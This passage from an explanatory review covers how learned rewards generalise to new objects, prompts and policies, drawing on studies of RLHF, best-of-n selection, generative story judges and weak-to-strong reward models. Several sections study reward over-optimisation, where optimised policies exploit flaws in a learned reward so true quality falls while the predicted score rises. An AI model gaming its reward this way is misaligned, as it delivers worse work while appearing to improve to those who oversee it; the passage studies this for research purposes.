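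This test was also easier than most transfer tests, because the reward network learned from clips of the new task and did not have to extrapolate to it. The method needs the same set of actions in both tasks, so it could not transfer labels from Hopper to the walker. The main comparisons include no imitated policy.

### Treating new objects as familiar ones

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward as it is and changes its input. Suppose a robot has learned to pack a paintbrush into a bag and now encounters modelling clay and a toothbrush. A reward based on appearance or names might favour the toothbrush, but the clay is the better match if the person meant to pack art supplies.

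Their method uses a language model, GPT-4o, to infer the person's intention by contrasting their demonstrations with ordinary trajectories, such as those from a shortest-path planner. In the new scene, GPT-4o identifies which objects serve the same purpose as an object from training. The program then replaces "clay" with "paintbrush" in the description of the scene, treats the toothbrush as irrelevant, and applies the old reward.

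Amin and colleagues fitted the reward to demonstrations by making the demonstrated trajectories more probable than the alternatives. They used comparisons only to test whether the reward gave the higher score to the trajectory a person would prefer. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, the reward did this more often than versions that matched objects by appearance or name, or that used the language model without an inferred intention. Its advantage over the next best method was about 20% in the two harder tasks and 7% in the other two.

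On a real arm, the reward scored small sets of possible trajectories, each moving a different object. It favoured packing the clay when the person wanted to pack art supplies, and storing an iPhone when the person wanted to store valuables. No new policy was trained in either setting. No policy learned by imitation was tested either, although the same substitution of objects could in principle help one.

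The study bears on comparisons only indirectly, because it tested only rewards learned from demonstrations. A reward fitted to comparisons also gives arbitrary scores to objects missing from its training data, and the substitution doesn't depend on how the reward was learned. Amin and colleagues say their method would work with other kinds of feedback. Their argument that substitution causes little error assumes that objects the language model rates as similar deserve similar rewards. If the model infers the wrong intention, such as "pack painting supplies", the robot will leave the clay behind.

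Substitution also can't repair a reward that is wrong about familiar objects or about how the robot moves. The program changes an object's identity but leaves the robot's position unchanged. It could replace clay with a paintbrush, but it couldn't replace the posture of an ant robot crawling on two working legs with a familiar one.

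## Evidence from language models, where the trajectory is a written response

A language model can write thousands of responses in the time a robot takes to move a bowl, so researchers can measure much more precisely how well a learned reward holds up when prompts and policies change. The setting is also simpler because the dynamics stay the same.

### A response as a trajectory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, describe this as reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics add that token to the text. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Many methods simplify this by treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as one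 action, as Liu and colleagues explain in their statistical survey.

To build a reward model, engineers usually replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number for the whole response. They then train the model on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in the reward can differ from prompt to prompt. The score of a cooking answer therefore can't be compared with that of a legal one. This doesn't harm training, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts.

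Whether a network has learned a reward or an advantage function also matters little here, because labellers compare complete responses to the same prompt and the dynamics are deterministic and never change. Conversations and tasks on live websites are different because the next state also depends on the user or the site.

That leaves new prompts, which are new starting states, and new styles of response, which appear when the policy changes. Some tests also change the labellers and their criteria, which can change the true reward.

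### Copied answers and learned rewards on new prompts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce example answers, so the resulting policy is learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from that policy and trains it further on a learned reward. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested which method works better on unfamiliar prompts.

Their main models had 7 billion parameters. For summarisation, they trained the imitation policy on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. They then used PPO to train the policy on the learned reward, and tested the policies on other Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction following, they tested existing models on three sets of instructions. One came from the same process as the training set, one came from a mixture of other sources,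 and the hardest asked for several linked steps at once.

In the third method tested, *best-of-16*, the imitated policy writes 16 responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. GPT-4 then chose between each method's output and a reference answer.

| Change of prompts | Methods from best to worst | Loss under the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts to news articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, imitation | Similar for all three |
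| Familiar to mixed instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, imitation | Similar for all three |
| Familiar to multi-step instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, imitation | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF beat imitation on every test set, but it held up clearly better than imitation only under the largest change. In head-to-head comparisons, RLHF and best-of-16 also each made a small gain against imitation on the mixed instructions, of about 3.5 percentage points.

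The result for news articles depends heavily on GPT-4's judgement. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF policy's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the imitated policy's summary 8% of the time. People preferred each policy's summary to the reference 30% of the time. A sample this small can't show that the two policies were equally good, but it doesn't confirm GPT-4's ranking either.

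These models are also far weaker than those of 2026, so the sizes of the effects are mostly of historical interest. In further tests on five sizes of another model family, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, larger RLHF policies tended to lose less performance on new prompts.

Theory offers some support for good generalisation. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on the generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The proof assumes that the reward is linear and that the data cover the relevant features. An unfamiliar kind of prompt may break the coverage assumption.

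### Practice and the learned reward

RLHF differs from imitation in that it trains the policy on its own outputs, including its mistakes, and uses a learned reward to do so. Either difference could explain its better results. Kirk and colleagues point to earlier work in which adversarial imitation generalised better than plain copying because it trained the policy on states outside the demonstrations. That would favour training on the policy's own outputs as the explanation.

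Best-of-16 helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on the policy's own outputs, because it uses the reward without that training. It still beat imitation on every test set. Choosing randomly among the 16 responses would have done no better than the imitated policy, so the improvement must come from selecting responses with the reward model. RLHF did better than best-of-16 on instruction following, so training on the policy's own outputs may have helped there, but the two methods also differ in how strongly they optimise the reward.

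The reward model itself still worked well on the news articles, predicting 71.6% of human choices between summaries, compared with 75.8% for Reddit posts. People agreed with one another about 66% of the time on the news summaries and about 70% on the Reddit ones, so the news choices were harder to predict. Kirk and colleagues think the reward model may not really have been worse at judging news summaries, and that best-of-16 did worse on news because the imitated policy wrote worse candidates. If so, the ability to judge summaries transferred better than the ability to write them, as one would expect from the argument for keeping a reward.

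The opposite control would keep the practice but replace the learned reward with a fixed rule, such as checking whether the answer to a sum is correct. Any advantage over imitation would then come from practice, so success with such rules in mathematics or programming is not evidence that a reward learned from comparisons transfers.

### Less varied responses

Training on the learned reward also made the responses much less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled several summaries of each post and measured how much they differed. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a measure of distinct word sequences fell from 0.79 after imitation to 0.07 after RLHF, and a measure of differences in meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06. In the main experiments, summaries of different posts lost much less variety. Best-of-16, which also uses a reward model, kept about as much variety as imitation, so using a reward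 model can't be the whole cause. A stronger KL penalty made the summaries both worse and less varied.

This could crowd later rounds of comparisons into a single style of summary, much as the HalfCheetah comparisons crowded around fast running.

### How the true score rises and then falls

Even when the prompts stay the same, optimising the reward moves the policy away from the responses that labellers compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects the true score, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons that the large model supplied. They then optimised each smaller model's score, either with PPO or by picking the best of n responses, and measured the result with the large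 model.

The true score rose at first and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. With the initial policy's score set to zero, these formulas fitted the true score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

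Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the score fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave much better results, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. A larger policy peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the true score at any given distance.

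Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in true reward by themselves. Suppose the errors are independent of the true reward and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Selecting responses with 2 more points of predicted reward then raises the true reward by 1 point on average, which is less than predicted but still an increase. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the comparison data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favouring length after it stops helping. The Feeding robot made the same kind of mistake when it pushed the spoon past the mouth.

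Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the value of new comparisons. If engineers split the same total distance into k rounds and refit the reward at the start of each, the final true score is higher than with a single round by βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. The calculation supports the view that learned rewards need new comparisons, but it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and they did not test it.

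### How many comparisons raise the peak

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the highest true score depends on the number of comparisons, M. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses, and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each. They tested the learned rewards on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

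The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If that trend continued, a further improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion in total. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The trend also held when random labelling errors changed a third of the labels.

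Aouad and colleagues prove a matching limit in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards. The limit also implies that the KL divergence an engineer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. However, their experiments only selected or reweighted the 8,192 responses from the original policy, and training a policy could produce responses outside that set.

### More accurate judges, worse stories

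The newest measurement, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), does include policy training. Language models learned to write stories while other language models judged them. The reference judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from votes on Reddit stories. On stories held out from its training, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. It then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and smaller judges learned from those labels.

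In each training step, the policy generated two stories for each prompt, a small judge with frozen weights chose between them, and an update made the chosen story more likely. Every policy was trained on its own stories in the same way, so comparing policies trained with different judges shows how much the judge contributes.

Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often on human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by an immediate-answer judge reached a higher peak. The table shows results for policies and judges with 4 billion parameters each. The results are Elo ratings, which convert wins and losses, as decided by the reference judge, into points.

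| Judge | Trained on the story comparisons? | Policy's peak rating | Rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning | Yes | 803 | 501 |
| Reasoning | No | at least 542 | 542 |
| Immediate answer | Yes | 961 | not stated |
| Immediate answer | No | 476 | not stated |

On the usual Elo scale, a drop from 803 to 501 means that the policy at its best would beat its final version about 85% of the time. The final version was also rated below a policy trained with a reasoning judge that had not been trained on the story comparisons. That judge chose correctly only 60.0% of the time on human-written stories, compared with 83.2% for the trained judge. Some reasoning judges from midway through training also produced better policies than later, more accurate versions.

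These results resemble those of Tien and colleagues, in which accurate robot rewards led to bad behaviour. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the written reasoning may not explain the difference between them. The reference judge is also a learned model and could be wrong about stories unlike those on Reddit. A small follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

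The rise and fall does not seem limited to one way of using a reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation also occurs when engineers train directly on comparisons or only select among finished responses.

### Reward models tested on other people's preferences

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on datasets with different prompts, responses and labelling methods. They used *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. This method can be used to study what happens when people supervise a system whose work they can't fully evaluate.

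The small teacher, with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, learned from half of a dataset's original labels and then labelled the other half. A student with 8 billion parameters learned from the teacher's labels. For comparison, the researchers trained the same student model on original labels instead. They used three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They tested each model on the dataset it was trained on and the other two in the same category.

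The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the Llama models predicted correctly on the helpfulness datasets, where guessing would score 50%. In each pair, the first number is for the student and the second is for the model trained on original labels.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7 / 79.3 | 54.4 / 61.0 | 68.7 / 73.5 |
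| Anthropic Helpful | 68.9 / 67.8 | 72.6 / 72.6 | 70.5 / 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 70.3 / 71.3 | 62.7 / 64.7 | 76.7 / 77.3 |

The student trained on HelpSteer3 with the teacher's weak labels was barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Accuracy was still only 61.0% with the original labels, so weak labels were only part of the problem. Across all 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, students scored an average of 6.4 points lower than a large model trained on the target dataset's own labels. The teacher's labels accounted for 1.2 points of that gap, and the other 5.2 remained even with the source dataset's original labels.

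The paper's results are somewhat better than its title suggests. Students outperformed their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 9 of 12 on familiar ones. But a gain on familiar data did not predict a similar gain on unfamiliar data. For instance, the Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless outperformed its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched its teacher on RAIL.

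It is hard to tell how much of the lost accuracy reflects a failure to generalise, because the datasets also differ in response length and in who labelled them. The preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People labelled both of these datasets, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. Two groups of labellers may want different things, in which case no single reward would suit both. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points in the summarisation test by Kirk and colleagues, where the comparisons of Reddit and news summaries came from one research project.

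Le and colleagues reduced the losses by penalising the student when its internal representations moved away from the pretrained model's. This *anchoring* cut the average gap on unfamiliar datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful. The equivalent Qwen student got 56.8% there, below its teacher's 59.4%. Some of what transfers therefore seems to come from pretraining, and fitting a reward to one narrow dataset can damage it.

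Most of these tests measured accuracy, but one small test used the rewards to pick the best of four responses from UltraFeedback. Anchoring raised the success rate of the reward trained on HelpSteer3 from 45.2% to 48.9%. Nobody trained a policy on these rewards, so they may contain errors that only stronger optimisation would expose.

### What applies to robots and games

Over-optimisation also happens outside language, as Ibarz and colleagues showed with Atari agents. But the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted are less likely to apply to robots, because a small change in a robot's choice of actions can take it far from familiar states.

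The policies and reward models in these experiments were also pretrained on large amounts of text. Good results on new prompts are therefore weak evidence about small reward networks trained on a single robot task, or about policies that start from random weights.

A new prompt is most like an unfamiliar level of a game, because it changes the state but leaves the rules the same. These experiments don't change the dynamics the way disabling an ant robot's legs or blocking a corridor does. A closer test would learn a reward for a language model that books travel on a website, then apply that reward after the site changes what its buttons do.
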